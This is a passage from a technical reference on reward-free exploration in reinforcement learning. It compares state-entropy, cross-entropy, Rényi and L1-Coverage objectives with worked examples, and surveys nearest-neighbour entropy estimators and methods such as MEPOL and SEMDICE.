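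The S⁵ figure comes from substituting ε = 1/S into the first term of Hazan's bound, S²A/ε³. Jin and colleagues say only that this many episodes suffice and that a sharper analysis may be possible. The figure could also be too low, because Hazan's bound has a second term, S³/ε⁶, which grows as S⁹ when ε = 1/S. Hazan's group derived both terms for smoothed state entropy.

State entropy does not offer the same protection. The comparison below, including the worked example, is this reference's own calculation.

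Let d* be the best achievable distribution for some objective, and let d′ be the distribution of any other policy. Mixtures are achievable, so the agent can always move a little way from d* towards d′. At the optimum, no such move can raise the objective. For the cross-entropy objective, this condition works out to

Σ d′(s)/d*(s) ≤ S.

No term in the sum is negative, so each one is at most S. The cross-entropy optimum therefore visits every state at least 1/S times as often as any policy can. For state entropy, the same condition is

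Σ d′(s) ln(1/d*(s)) ≤ H(d*) ≤ ln S.

Suppose that some policy spends a share p of its time in a certain state. The term for that state is p ln(1/d*(s)), which can be at most ln S, and this gives

d*(s) ≥ S^(−1/p).

The share p is now in the exponent. With 100 states, the two lower limits are:

| Best share any policy can achieve | Lower limit, cross-entropy | Lower limit, state entropy |
|---|---|---|
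| 0.5 | 0.005 | 10⁻⁴ |
| 0.1 | 0.001 | 10⁻²⁰ |
| 0.05 | 0.0005 | 10⁻⁴⁰ |
| 0.01 | 0.0001 | 10⁻²⁰⁰ |

These are worst cases, and the maximum-entropy policy does far better in many environments. But even a small example can produce a similarly hopeless share.

### One visit in 10²⁰ episodes

An environment has 102 states, and each episode starts in state u and lasts two steps. Action A leads to one of 100 other states, each equally likely. Action B leads to a state s* with probability 0.1 and otherwise back to u. An agent that always chooses B is in s* on the second step of one episode in ten, so the largest possible share of visits to s* over both steps is 0.05.

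If the agent chooses B with probability b, the shares are

d(u) = 0.5 + 0.45b, d(s*) = 0.05b, and (1 − b)/200 for each of the 100 other states.

Each objective now has a single best value of b:

| Objective | Share of visits to s* | Episodes per visit to s* |
|---|---|---|
| State entropy | 5 × 10⁻²¹ | 10²⁰ |
| Rényi entropy of order 1/2 (explained below) | 6 × 10⁻⁵ | about 8,300 |
| Cross-entropy objective | 5 × 10⁻⁴ | about 1,000 |
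| Best possible | 0.05 | 10 |

The first number follows from the reward −ln d(s). Action A always leads to a state with a share of about 1/200, which gives a reward of ln 200 = 5.30. Action B leads back to u nine times in ten, and u gives only ln 2 = 0.69 because the agent is there at least half the time. For B to average 5.30 too, s* must give 46.7, which requires a share of e^(−46.7), or 5 × 10⁻²¹. Under the cross-entropy objective, the reward is proportional to 1/d(s), and s* must give about ten times the reward of one of the other 100 states, so its share must be about a tenth of that state's.

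An agent can reach the neglected state s* with probability 0.1, far above Jin and colleagues' significance threshold of about 6 × 10⁻⁵ for ε = 0.05. If a designer later rewards visits to s*, the right policy is to always choose B, but a planner with data from the maximum-entropy policy would have no evidence that B ever leads there.

The problem is also hard to detect from the entropy score. Giving up B entirely lowers entropy from its maximum of 2.996 nats by only 5 × 10⁻²¹ nats. The cross-entropy optimum has 0.019 nats less entropy than the maximum, but its visits to s* are 10¹⁷ times as frequent as those of the maximum-entropy policy.

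Leaving out a single state also barely lowers entropy in environments where the agent can easily reach every state. An even spread over S − 1 of S states has an entropy of ln(S − 1), about 1/S below the maximum. With 1,000 states, a policy within 0.05 nats of the maximum could never visit 48 of them.

Smoothing removes some of the cross-entropy objective's protection. Hazan's group added σ = 1/√S to each share. In the example σ is about 0.1, so the reward for s* cannot exceed 10.1, while each of the 100 other states is worth about 9.6. A one-in-ten chance of 10.1 is worth less than a certain 9.6, so a policy that maximizes the smoothed cross-entropy objective also gives up B. To protect a state, σ has to be small compared with the share of visits the state should get.

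### Counting actions as well as states

Maximising the entropy of state-action pairs is a simple fix for this example. Choosing B in u then counts as a pair to cover, and it is easy to cover because an agent that always chooses B spends 95% of its time on that pair. If every state has two actions and the agent follows the same rule on both steps, the best policy chooses B about 1.1% of the time. The share of s* rises to about 6 × 10⁻⁴, slightly more than under the cross-entropy objective.

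The repair does not work when a failed attempt uses up many of the agent's steps. In one example, episodes last 101 steps. The agent spends the first 50 in a hall, where its actions have no effect, and then one step at a door, where it chooses A or B. Action A sends it to one of 100 rooms for the last 50 steps. Action B sends it to s* for those 50 steps with probability 0.1, and otherwise back to the hall until the episode ends.

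Trying B at the door adds little entropy because that choice takes up only one step in 101, while going back to the already crowded hall reduces entropy over 50 steps. Even when entropy is measured over state-action pairs, the maximum-entropy policy gives s* a share of about 7 × 10⁻¹⁸, although 0.05 is possible. The cross-entropy objective again gives it about 5 × 10⁻⁴.

### Rényi entropy: a theorem that breaks down at Shannon's

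Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2020), in *Exploration by Maximizing Rényi Entropy for Reward-Free RL Framework*, saw the same weakness in Shannon entropy and proposed a different measure. The Rényi entropy of order α is

H_α(d) = ln(Σ d^α)/(1 − α).

Rényi entropy of order α becomes Shannon entropy as α approaches 1. At α = 0, it is the logarithm of the number of states (or state-action pairs) that the policy visits. For orders between 0 and 1, maximising it rewards a state in proportion to d^(α−1), where d is the probability of visiting that state. This reward grows much faster than a logarithm as d approaches zero.

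The motivation for using low-order Rényi entropy comes from a version of the coupon collector's problem, which asks how many packets a collector must buy to get every coupon in a series. In a deterministic environment, the data are sufficient for planning once they contain every state-action pair at least once. The expected number of samples needed rises sharply when any one pair becomes rare. Low-order Rényi entropy drops steeply in that case, but Shannon entropy can stay high.

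They apply the measure to state-action pairs. In one of their examples, the agent moves through a row of five states and can either step forward or return to the start. The policy with the highest state entropy never takes some of the actions, so its data are useless if the designer later rewards one of them. The policy that maximises Rényi entropy of order 1/2 over pairs needs 44 samples on average to collect all ten pairs.

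Their theorem covers environments with randomness. For each step of the episode, take a policy that maximises the Rényi entropy of the state-action pairs at that step, and collect data by picking one of these L policies at random for each episode. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the data suffice for every reward after

(L²SA/ε)^((2−α)/(1−α)) × L/A

episodes. As α approaches 0, the exponent approaches 2 and the bound becomes L⁵S²A/ε², the same as the first term of Jin and colleagues. As α approaches 1, the exponent grows without limit.

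A diverging upper bound leaves open whether Shannon entropy fails, since a better proof might give a finite bound. The condition used above for cross-entropy answers this question for the share of visits to a single state. For Rényi entropy, that condition gives d*(s) ≥ p^(1/(1−α))/S, where p is again the largest share any policy can achieve. The last column of the table uses the two-step example again.

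| Order α | Exponent in the theorem | Lower limit on the share | Actual share of s* |
|---|---|---|---|
| close to 0 | 2 | p/S | 5 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 1/2 | 3 | p²/S | 6 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 0.9 | 11 | p¹⁰/S | 2 × 10⁻⁹ |
| 1 (Shannon) | infinite | S^(−1/p) | 5 × 10⁻²¹ |

The first row matches the cross-entropy objective because the reward d^(α−1) becomes 1/d as α goes to zero. Low orders are therefore best in theory, but when Zhang and colleagues trained agents to explore a series of rooms, order 1/2 worked better than Shannon entropy, while order 0 tended to be unstable and did slightly worse. A reward of 1/d depends heavily on the estimate of d where the agent has the least data.

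The theorem also assumes the agent already has policies that maximise entropy exactly, and it does not count the episodes needed to find them. In the same paper, the group tested whether a planner could use the data.

### L1-Coverage: comparing policies instead of counting states

All the bounds so far grow with the number of states, which makes them useless for an agent that sees camera images and may never see the same one twice. Amortila, Foster and Krishnamurthy (2024), in *Scalable Online Exploration via Coverability*, propose an objective without this problem. Let d_p be the distribution of state-action pairs, at a given step, under a mixture of policies, and let d_π be the distribution under any single policy π. L1-Coverage is the average of

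d_π(s, a) / (d_p(s, a) + ε d_π(s, a))

over the pairs that π visits, for whichever policy π makes this average largest. The agent looks for the mixture with the lowest value. Each ratio compares how often π visits a pair with how often the mixture does. The small number ε keeps any single ratio from exceeding 1/ε, so a pair that is hard for every policy to reach cannot dominate the average.

In the two-step example, if we count only second-step states and set ε to zero, a mixture that chooses A and B equally often has an L1-Coverage of 2, because every state is at least half as likely under the mixture as under any policy. The cross-entropy optimum scores about 100 and the state-entropy optimum about 10¹⁹. Under the cross-entropy optimum, the agent goes through A 99% of the time because there are 100 states behind it. The number of states behind A doesn't affect L1-Coverage, since a single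 policy covers all 100 together. The even mixture visits s* in one episode in 20, which is half the highest possible rate.

Amortila and colleagues prove that data with low L1-Coverage work for any reward. If a prediction's average squared error is small on the data, its average error is small under every policy, with L1-Coverage as the conversion factor. The lowest achievable L1-Coverage is at most SA in an environment with S states and A actions. If the environment generates images from a few hidden states, this bound becomes the number of hidden states times A, regardless of how many different images there are.

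To find a good mixture, the agent adds one policy at a time, as in Hazan's method. When the states can be listed, the reward for a pair is proportional to 1/(1 + n), where n is the sum of the shares that earlier policies gave to the pair. After 1/ε policies, an equal mixture is within a logarithmic factor of the limit SA. The paper also gives algorithms for unknown environments. One of them estimates a model, computes a mixture that covers the model well, uses it to collect more data and repeats. This algorithm needs a class of candidate models that includes the true one. Its bound grows with 1/ε⁴ or faster, which the authors expect to improve.

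They tested the planning method on MountainCar, dividing the car's positions and speeds into 132 cells and always starting near the bottom of the valley. Over 10 runs, L1-Coverage reached about twice as many cells as MaxEnt, the algorithm from Hazan's group, or a uniform-exploration baseline. Only L1-Coverage explored both hills. In a footnote, they report that MaxEnt's mixture had higher entropy than L1-Coverage's even though it reached fewer cells, and suggest that entropy may not be the best measure of exploration.

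The footnote agrees with the calculations above, but the experiment is not a clean test of state entropy. According to the paper's appendix, the MaxEnt agent's reward was the gradient of KL(uniform ‖ d), the cross-entropy form, which in theory protects rare states. The agent used the code of Hazan's group with its original settings, so smoothing may have removed that protection. The planner, a basic policy-gradient method, may also have failed to find the rare states. For L1-Coverage, the authors replaced the 1 in the reward with a small number, which makes unvisited cells stand out more, and found that this helped the planner. The comparison is therefore partly between two reward scales. It covers one small environment, and the authors call it a proof of concept.

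### How hard should the agent chase the rarest state?

State entropy, Rényi entropy and the cross-entropy objective differ in how fast the reward for a state grows as its visits become rarer: as −ln d, as a power between 0 and 1 of 1/d, or as 1/d itself. Gu, Mitra and Javidi (2026), in *From Relative Entropy to Minimax*, continue the series in the other direction. Their objectives give each state-action pair the reward

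(μ/d)^ρ,

where μ is a weight that the designer sets for each pair and ρ is at least 1. With ρ = 1 and equal weights, this is the cross-entropy objective for pairs. With ρ = 2, the agent minimises a weighted average of μ/d. If the weights reflect how random each transition is, this is the same as minimising the total error in the estimated transition probabilities. As ρ goes to infinity, only the pair with the largest μ/d counts.

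In the two-step example with equal weights on states, setting ρ = 2 raises the share of s* to about 0.0015. In the worst-case limit, s* and the 100 other states each get a share of about 0.0045.

More pressure to visit a rare state is not always better. Suppose B reaches s* once in a million tries instead of once in ten. To give s* the same share as the other states, the agent would have to choose B in 99.99% of episodes, and it would learn almost nothing about the rest of the environment. Yet s* would barely matter to any reward at ordinary accuracy, by the argument about insignificant states. Under the cross-entropy objective, the agent still chooses B in about 1% of episodes, as before, because that objective's reward depends on the state's share relative to the largest share possible.

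If each pair's weight μ is the largest share that any policy can give it, then the largest μ/d is exactly the worst coverage ratio, which Jin and colleagues bound. But an agent in an unknown environment does not know these weights. To find them, it would have to try to reach each pair in turn, which is the demanding first step of their algorithm.

Gu and colleagues maximise their objectives with a variant of the Frank–Wolfe algorithm and prove that the error shrinks roughly as t^(−1/3) after t steps. They assume that the agent knows the transition probabilities and that every policy leads to a unique long-run distribution. A constant in the proof grows as (1/η)^(ρ+1), where η is a lower limit on any pair's share, so going from ρ = 1 to ρ = 2 multiplies the constant by about 1/η. The paper contains no experiments.

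Amortila and colleagues give another reason for caution about the worst case, a one-step problem in which some mixture has an L1-Coverage of at most 2 but every mixture has an unbounded worst ratio for a single pair. This cannot happen with finitely many states, because the cross-entropy optimum keeps the ratio for every state below S. In very large state spaces, an average over each policy's visits may be the strongest kind of coverage an agent can achieve.

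### Even visits that reveal nothing

An agent that covers the states well may still not have tried the right actions. Viteri and colleagues, in a paper published in October 2026, give an example with three states and two possible worlds. From the start state, the action "test" leads to the first end state in one world and to the second in the other, while "random" leads to either end state with equal probability in both worlds. The agent then stays in the end state it reached.

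If the agent tests with probability p, the two end states account for γ(1 + p)/2 and γ(1 − p)/2 of its discounted visits, and the start state always accounts for 1 − γ. These shares are most even when p is zero, so every policy with maximum state entropy chooses "random". Its history then looks the same in both worlds however long it runs, and predicting the result of a test from that history is no better than guessing.

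The problem here is that the data lack a state-action pair, whereas in the two-step example the agent neglected a state. The agent visits both end states equally often, and the cross-entropy objective for states also has its maximum at p = 0. Maximising the entropy of state-action pairs makes the agent test in some runs, about 17% of them when γ = 0.9. Over many episodes in the same world, that gives a planner plenty of data. In any one run, the agent still has an 83% chance of learning nothing about which world it is in.

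Viteri and colleagues limit the result to a policy evaluated on a single run, and note that training with repeated resets is a different situation. Hazan's algorithm, for instance, would discover the effect of "test" while learning the transitions, even though the policy it returns never takes that action. The designer may therefore need to keep the records from training, because those collected with the finished policy alone may not be good enough for a later reward.

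## How is state entropy estimated when states cannot be counted?

A robot with continuous joint angles practically never returns to the same state, so there are no repeat visits to count. Hazan's group divided the space into cells, but the number of cells grows exponentially with the number of coordinates. Seven coordinates with ten bins each make ten million cells. If the agent takes 10,000 steps and every state lands in its own cell, the entropy of the counts is ln 10,000 = 9.21 nats, wherever those cells are. A policy that stays in one corner then scores the same as one that crosses the whole room. Larger cells produce repeat visits, but the counts then miss any movement within a cell.

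*Multimodal Reward Shaping for Efficient Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (Yuan, Pun and colleagues, 2021) bounds the error of such counts. With S cells and T steps, the total error in the estimated shares is at most about √(S/T), ignoring constants. For ten million cells and 10,000 steps, the bound is about 32, which guarantees nothing because two distributions can differ by at most 2 in total.

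In a continuous space, a density f(s) takes the place of the share d(s), and an integral takes the place of the sum:

H(f) = − ∫ f(s) ln f(s) ds.

If an agent spreads its time evenly over a stretch of length 10, the density is 0.1 and the entropy is ln 10 = 2.30 nats. Over a stretch of length 1/2, the entropy is negative, at −0.69 nats. Switching from metres to centimetres adds ln 100 = 4.61 nats per coordinate, so the entropies of two policies can be compared only if both are computed in the same coordinates.

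### A network that learns the density

One way to get −ln f(s) is to train a model of the density. Lee, Eysenbach and colleagues (2019), in *Efficient Exploration via State Marginal Matching*, fit a neural network q(s) to the states the agent visits and reward the agent with

r(s) = ln p*(s) − ln q(s),

where p* is a target distribution that the designer chooses. If p* is uniform, its term is constant and the agent maximises state entropy. A designer can also give dangerous states a low target density to keep the agent away from them.

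Training is a game like the one between Tiapkin's forecaster and sampler. If each side responds only to the other's latest move, the agent rushes to the half of the environment that q currently underrates, q catches up, and the agent rushes back. Lee and colleagues observed this oscillation in a grid world. Their remedy is fictitious play, an old method from game theory in which each player responds to the average of the opponent's past moves:

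1. Fit q to the stored states of all policies so far.
2. Train a policy on the reward r(s) with an ordinary reinforcement learning method.
3. Add the new policy's states to the store, and repeat.

At the end, the agent picks one of the policies at random for each episode. This mixture is much like the one in Hazan's method, but a network replaces the visit counts.

In the grid world, where the researchers could compute q exactly, the method spread its visits evenly across states, while curiosity-driven and count-based agents spent too much time in a deliberately noisy state. The harder tests used a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses each state and reconstructs it. On a simulated robot arm with a block, state entropy after a million steps was at least as high as with earlier methods. A real three-fingered hand using the method turned a knob further in both directions than with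 soft actor-critic. Without averaging over past policies, the agent found hidden goals only about as well as a curiosity-driven agent, and the researchers conclude that the averaging matters more than the choice of density model.

Mutti, Pratissoli and Restelli (2020), in *Task-Agnostic Exploration via Policy Gradient of a Non-Parametric State Entropy Estimate*, could not get the method to do significantly better than random actions on their own tasks. The reward is also most sensitive to errors in the estimated density q where the model has the least data. If q is 0.001 in a rarely visited region where the true density is 0.0001, the reward there is 2.3 nats too low.

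### From distances to entropy

The other way is to skip the model and look at how far apart the visited states are. Take n states from the agent's runs. Around each state sᵢ, draw a ball that just reaches its k-th nearest neighbour, at distance Rᵢ. The ball holds k of the other states, or about a share k/n of the sample. If the density hardly changes inside the ball, that share is also roughly the density times the ball's volume Vᵢ, so

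f(sᵢ) ≈ k/(n Vᵢ).

Averaging −ln f(sᵢ) over the sample, with a correction explained below, gives the nearest-neighbour entropy estimate:

Ĥ = (1/n) Σ ln(n Vᵢ/k) + ln k − Ψ(k).

In m dimensions, Vᵢ = π^(m/2) Rᵢ^m / Γ(m/2 + 1), where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. Vᵢ is 2Rᵢ on a line and πRᵢ² in a plane. Ψ is the digamma function, which for a whole number k equals −0.577 + 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(k − 1).

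The last two terms correct a bias. The true probability of landing inside the ball varies from sample to sample. It averages about k/n, but its logarithm averages Ψ(k) − ln n, which is less than ln(k/n) because the logarithm is concave. Without the correction, the estimate would be too low by ln k − Ψ(k), which is 0.577 for k = 1, 0.130 for k = 4 and 0.010 for k = 50.

Suppose an agent can move along a line from 0 to 10, and six of its states are at 1, 2, 2.5, 6, 6.25 and 8.25. With k = 1:

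| State | Distance to nearest neighbour | Length of ball | Estimated density | −ln of density |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 0.083 | 2.485 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.167 | 1.792 |
| 2.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.167 | 1.792 |
| 6 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.333 | 1.099 |
| 6.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.333 | 1.099 |
| 8.25 | 2 | 4 | 0.042 | 3.178 |

The last column averages 1.907, and adding 0.577 gives an estimate of 2.484 nats, which is the entropy of an agent that spreads its time evenly over a length of 12. The line is only 10 long, so the true entropy cannot exceed 2.303 nats. With k = 2 the estimate is 2.583 nats, which is also too high. Errors of half a nat are normal with so few points. A larger k makes the estimate less noisy, but it also makes the balls bigger, so the density is more likely to vary inside them.

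For any fixed k, the estimate provably converges to the true entropy as n grows if the samples are independent, but a robot's successive states are not. If the robot moves slowly, a state's nearest neighbours may just be the states immediately before and after it. The distances then depend more on the robot's speed than on how often it visits the area.

### MEPOL: raising the estimate directly

Mutti and colleagues built a training method, MEPOL (Maximum Entropy POLicy optimization), around this estimate. It trains a single policy and needs neither a density model nor a mixture. One round goes as follows:

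1. Run the current policy to collect a batch of states. For the four-legged Ant robot, a batch was 20 runs of 500 steps.
2. Find each state's k nearest neighbours in the batch and compute the volume of its ball. In most of the experiments k was 4.
3. Consider a slightly different policy, and reweight the batch instead of collecting new states. A state's weight is the product, over all the actions that led to it, of the new policy's probability for the action divided by the old policy's. Scale the weights to add up to 1.
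4. Estimate the new policy's entropy by replacing the share k/n in each ball with Wᵢ, the total weight of the k neighbours: Ĥ = − Σ (Wᵢ/k) ln(Wᵢ/Vᵢ) + ln k − Ψ(k).
5. Adjust the policy's parameters a little in the direction that raises this estimate. Repeat steps 3 to 5 until the new state distribution has moved too far from the old one, then collect a new batch.

If the policy has not changed, every weight is 1/n and the formula in step 4 reduces to the ordinary estimate. The distances stay fixed throughout a round and only the weights change. The gradient is

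− Σ (∇Wᵢ/k) (1 + ln(Wᵢ/Vᵢ)),

so the policy shifts weight towards states in sparse neighbourhoods, where Wᵢ/Vᵢ is small. (The published theorem has Vᵢ in place of the 1, which looks like a slip in the differentiation.)

The limit in step 5, called a trust region, is there because each weight is a product of many factors. If the new policy makes each of 500 actions just 1% more likely, the weight of the last state grows by a factor of 1.01⁵⁰⁰, or about 145. A few states then dominate the estimate. Mutti and colleagues derive a formula for the estimate's variance, whose main terms grow with the spread of the weights. The formula shows what drives the noise, but it is approximate because the derivation leaves out the covariances between its terms.

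They estimate the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the old and new distributions as (1/n) Σ ln((k/n)/Wᵢ), and stop updating when it exceeds a threshold. The threshold was 15 nats in all five main environments. This is very loose, because at 15 nats the old and new densities differ by a factor of about three million in a typical visited state. A cap of 30 gradient steps per batch probably did more to keep the updates small.

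Scoring MEPOL by the estimate it maximises would favour it over other methods. The researchers therefore also counted visits on a two-dimensional grid, the kind of measure Hazan's group had used:

| Policy | MountainCar | Ant | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| MEPOL | 4.31 | 3.67 | 1.92 |
| MaxEnt | 3.36 | 1.92 | 0.96 |
| Random actions | 1.98 | 1.86 | 0.84 |

In MountainCar, MEPOL's entropy corresponds to an even spread over about 74 cells, compared with 29 for MaxEnt and 7 for random actions. The agents trained for 5 million steps in MountainCar and 20 million in Ant and Humanoid. Ant learned to jump and rotate, and Humanoid learned to crawl and stand up.

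The comparison puts MaxEnt at a disadvantage in one respect, because the researchers measured its entropy over a single batch, whereas Hazan's group had counted all the states collected during training. The researchers also let the MaxEnt agent switch between the policies in its mixture at every step, as the original code does. The theory requires switching once per episode, which they report gave worse results.

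The length of the training runs also affects coverage. In a grid world with four rooms, a policy trained on 200-step runs did not have time to cover all the rooms and concentrated on places that were easy to reach. Its coverage stayed poor even when it ran for longer. In Humanoid, which has no walls, the policy kept spreading out in longer runs.

### The distance as a reward

The volume of a ball is a constant times Rᵢ^m, so the nearest-neighbour estimate is just m times the average of ln Rᵢ, plus a constant that does not depend on the policy. An average over visited states of one number per state has the form of an average reward. The agent can therefore earn

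r(s) = ln(distance from s to its k-th nearest neighbour)

at each step, and any reinforcement learning method can maximise it. Up to a constant factor and a constant shift, this is the reward −ln d(s) of Hazan's method with an estimate in place of the true density. On the line, the isolated state at 8.25 earns 0.69 and the crowded states at 6 and 6.25 earn −1.39 each.

The estimate extends easily to several agents. *K-Myriad* (De Paola, Mutti and colleagues, 2026) trains up to 50 policies at once in hundreds or thousands of simulated copies of an environment, and pools all the states before measuring the distances between them. A state's nearest neighbour may then belong to another policy, so each policy gains by going where the others do not. The policies share one network except for their last layers.

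Many methods change the reward slightly. According to the survey by Xie and colleagues, RE3 uses ln(R + 1) instead of ln R, which keeps the reward finite when two states coincide. The added 1 also makes the agent's objective depend on the units of distance, whereas with ln R, rescaling all coordinates by the same factor only shifts every reward by the same amount. When distances are much smaller than 1, ln(R + 1) is almost proportional to the distance, so the agent has much less reason to leave a crowded region for a moderately crowded one than with ln R.

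### What old data measure

The neighbours have to come from the current policy, because the agent should raise that policy's entropy. Collecting a fresh batch for every update takes a lot of experience. Off-policy methods need less because they store old transitions in a replay buffer and learn from them many times. Two widely used exploration methods, APT and Proto-RL, also take the neighbours from such a buffer. The distance then measures how rare a state is among everything the agent has done, so the reward raises the entropy of the buffer.

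Suppose an agent has spent 90 steps in a left room and 10 in a right room. The reward computed from the buffer is −ln 0.9 = 0.11 in the left room and −ln 0.1 = 2.30 in the right. The policy that maximizes this reward always stays in the right room, so it has no entropy between rooms. After 80 more steps there, the buffer holds 90 steps from each room, even though the current policy visits only one.

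Each policy in this process corrects the imbalance left by earlier policies, as in fictitious play. The buffer holds states from the whole series of policies, so its states can be well spread even if no single policy's are. This may be good enough for a designer who wants the data, but it is a problem if the designer keeps only the last policy, as in most pretraining.

*SEMDICE* (Lee, Sun and Abbeel, 2025) compared the entropy of the buffer with the entropy of the policy in 100 random environments with 20 states and 4 actions. An agent with the reward −ln d(s), computed from the buffer, brought the entropy of its buffer close to the maximum, but the entropy of its policy stayed below the maximum. An agent that used only fresh data found the best policy but needed about 100 times as many samples as SEMDICE, the paper's own method. Importance weights, as in MEPOL, could in principle correct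 for the old data, but over long runs the products of probability ratios vary too much for this to work well.

### SEMDICE: solving for the visits

SEMDICE avoids these products by searching over visitation distributions instead of policies. As in small problems, the achievable distributions are those that satisfy a set of linear constraints. Within these constraints, SEMDICE maximises

H(d) − α × (divergence of d from the buffer),

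where the second term, with weight α, discourages solutions far from the stored data. Lee, Sun and Abbeel convert this into a minimisation over two functions of the state, μ(s) and ν(s). At the solution,

μ(s) = −ln d(s) − 1,

which is exactly the reward in Hazan's method. But d is now the distribution of the policy that the method is looking for, not that of the buffer. The function ν(s) acts as the long-run value of collecting this reward from s onwards. Together they give

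e(s, a) = μ(s) + γ E[ν(next state)] − ν(s),

which is roughly how much better action a is than what the agent can otherwise expect in state s. The higher e(s, a) is, the more the solution raises the share of that pair above its share in the buffer. A final step trains a policy to prefer the actions with the highest ratios.

If the states are few enough to list, this is a single convex problem. Among the methods that learn from old data, only SEMDICE converged to the best policy in the random environments, and it did so even when the buffer contained only random actions. In larger problems, neural networks represent μ and ν, the problem is no longer convex in their parameters, and there is no proof of convergence.

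On MountainCar, SEMDICE covered more of the space at each stage measured (10,000, 100,000 and 200,000 steps), while the policies of APT, Proto-RL and MEPOL kept changing. MEPOL's earlier success came with much more data. It trained on 650 batches of 8,000 states, and 200,000 steps make only 25 such batches. The result therefore shows that SEMDICE learns faster, not that MEPOL fails when it has enough data. On a standard benchmark of simulated robots, SEMDICE reached the highest estimated entropy with a walker and a robot arm, and came close to the highest with a four-legged robot.

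The practical version still makes two approximations. It estimates one term of the objective, a sum over all states, by sampling from the buffer. Doing this correctly requires the buffer's density at each sampled state, so the method still needs density estimation. It also replaces the expected value of the next state with the value of the single recorded next state, which biases the objective unless the environment is deterministic. Because the solution reweights the buffer, it cannot give any weight to states missing from it, so the agent has to keep collecting data to reach such states.

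### Predicting where the agent will go

Bolland, Lambrechts and Ernst (2024), in *Off-Policy Maximum Entropy RL with Future State and Action Visitation Measures*, change the objective so that old data become easier to use. They train a model of d(x | s, a), the discounted share of time the agent will spend in state x after taking action a in state s. The agent earns more for actions after which its future visits are well spread. The distribution satisfies

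d(x | s, a) = (1 − γ) P(x | s, a) + γ E[d(x | s′, a′)],

where s′ is the next state and a′ the current policy's action there. The next state itself accounts for a share 1 − γ of the future, and everything after it accounts for the rest.

This equation lets the model learn from old data. A stored transition shows where action a led from state s, which does not depend on the policy that chose a. The only policy in the equation is the current one, which supplies a′. Bolland and colleagues prove that each application of the right-hand side shrinks the distance between any guess and the true distribution by a factor of γ. The model can therefore learn from single stored transitions, in the same way ordinary methods learn long-run values.

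In practice, the method uses several future steps from the recorded data to make learning more stable, but the actions in those steps come from old policies. Importance weights would again be the correct remedy, but the method omits them to reduce noise. It instead uses a small buffer that is refreshed often, which leaves some dependence on old policies. Learning also becomes unstable when γ is close to 1.

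The new objective can rank policies differently from state entropy. Like the single-run entropy of Mutti, De Santi and Restelli, it gives a higher score to a policy that visits both of two rooms in one run than to a policy that picks one room at random and stays there.

In small grid worlds, a comparable agent that maximised ordinary (discounted) state entropy usually spread its visits slightly more evenly. But the agent with the new objective reached the goal considerably more often while exploring, although neither agent was rewarded for doing so. The researchers suggest that the agent with the new objective saw more of the grid within each run. They tested only environments with discrete states, where the model is a table of probabilities. A continuous space would again require a density model.

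They also derive a lower bound on an exploring policy's performance on any task with non-negative rewards. The bound depends on the largest difference between the logarithms of two visitation distributions across all state-action pairs. A single badly neglected pair makes it nearly useless, even if the policy visits all the other pairs evenly. The agent's reward, by contrast, is based on an average, so, like state entropy, it only weakly discourages neglecting rare states.

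### Why dimensions are expensive

The nearest-neighbour estimate works if the density is nearly constant inside each ball. In one or two dimensions the balls are tiny, but they grow quickly with the number of coordinates. Setting k/(n V) equal to the true density gives the typical distance to a neighbour. For states spread evenly over a cube with sides of length 1, and k = 4, the results are:

| Dimensions | Distance to 4th neighbour among 10,000 states | States needed for a distance of 0.1 | Distance where density is ten times lower |
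|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0002 | 20 | 10 times as far |
| 2 | 0.011 | 130 | 3.2 times as far |
| 7 | 0.26 | 8.5 million | 1.39 times as far |
| 24 | 0.94 | 2 × 10²⁷ | 1.10 times as far |

The last three rows match the numbers of coordinates MEPOL used for MountainCar, Ant and Humanoid, and 10,000 is its batch size for Ant and Humanoid. In 24 dimensions, a ball around the centre of the cube extends well beyond its faces, so the "local" density is an average over nearly all the states the agent has visited and a good deal of empty space. No realistic amount of data would fix this, so convergence for large n is of little practical use in high dimensions.

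The last column shows a related problem for the distance reward. In 24 dimensions, if the agent visits one region a tenth as often as another, states in the less visited region are only 10% farther from their neighbours. Small, irrelevant variations in a coordinate, or a poor choice of units, can easily outweigh that difference.

Yuan and colleagues write that the error of entropy-based methods grows exponentially with the size of the state space. Their proof covers count-based estimates, whose error grows with the square root of the number of cells, and so exponentially with the number of coordinates. They give no proof for nearest-neighbour estimates. The table is a worst case in one sense, because if a robot's joints move together, its states may lie close to a surface with far fewer dimensions than the robot has coordinates. The size of the balls then depends on the dimension of that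 surface.

An estimate can also be very inaccurate and still rise when the agent spreads out. MEPOL's Humanoid policy is evidence of this. It maximised the estimate in 24 dimensions, and its entropy on the independent two-dimensional grid was twice that of MaxEnt. The group's most extreme test, a grid world with 200 dimensions, is less convincing because the estimated entropy, which also rose, was the only measure of success.

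Mutti and colleagues kept the dimension low by choosing coordinates by hand. For Ant, they measured distances in only 7 of the 29 coordinates, those for the position and orientation of the body. They left out velocities because these fluctuate and because spreading out in velocity can reduce the spread in position. Such choices determine which differences between states count as exploration, and they require a designer who knows what the coordinates mean. In camera images, no pixel has a fixed meaning, so a learned encoder has to supply the coordinates.

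## How are states compared when the agent sees images?

The nearest-neighbour estimate needs only a distance between any two states, and an agent with a camera could compute that distance from pixel values. But pixel distances are a poor guide to how different two situations are. In a grey image of 84 × 84 pixels with brightness between 0 and 1, dimming every pixel by 0.05 gives a Euclidean distance of 0.05 × √7,056 = 4.2 from the original. Removing a black key that covers 3 × 3 pixels of a white wall gives a distance of √9 = 3, so the slight dimming counts as a larger change than the key's disappearance.

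In *State Entropy Maximization with Random Encoders for Efficient Exploration*, Seo, Chen and colleagues (2021) saw this effect with a simulated robot. When the background colour varied at random, an image's nearest neighbours in pixel space were images with a similar background, regardless of the robot's joint positions.

The usual remedy is an encoder, a network that turns each image into a short vector. The agent then measures distances between vectors, so the encoder determines what counts as a new state. But the encoder needs varied images to learn from, and the agent needs a good encoder to find them. *Reinforcement Learning with Prototypical Representations* (Yarats et al., 2021) calls this a "chicken and egg problem". An encoder trained only on images of the left room may map all images of the right room to nearly the same vector. The agent then gets little reward for visiting the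 right room, so it stays away, and the encoder never gets the images that would improve it.

### APT: recognising an altered image

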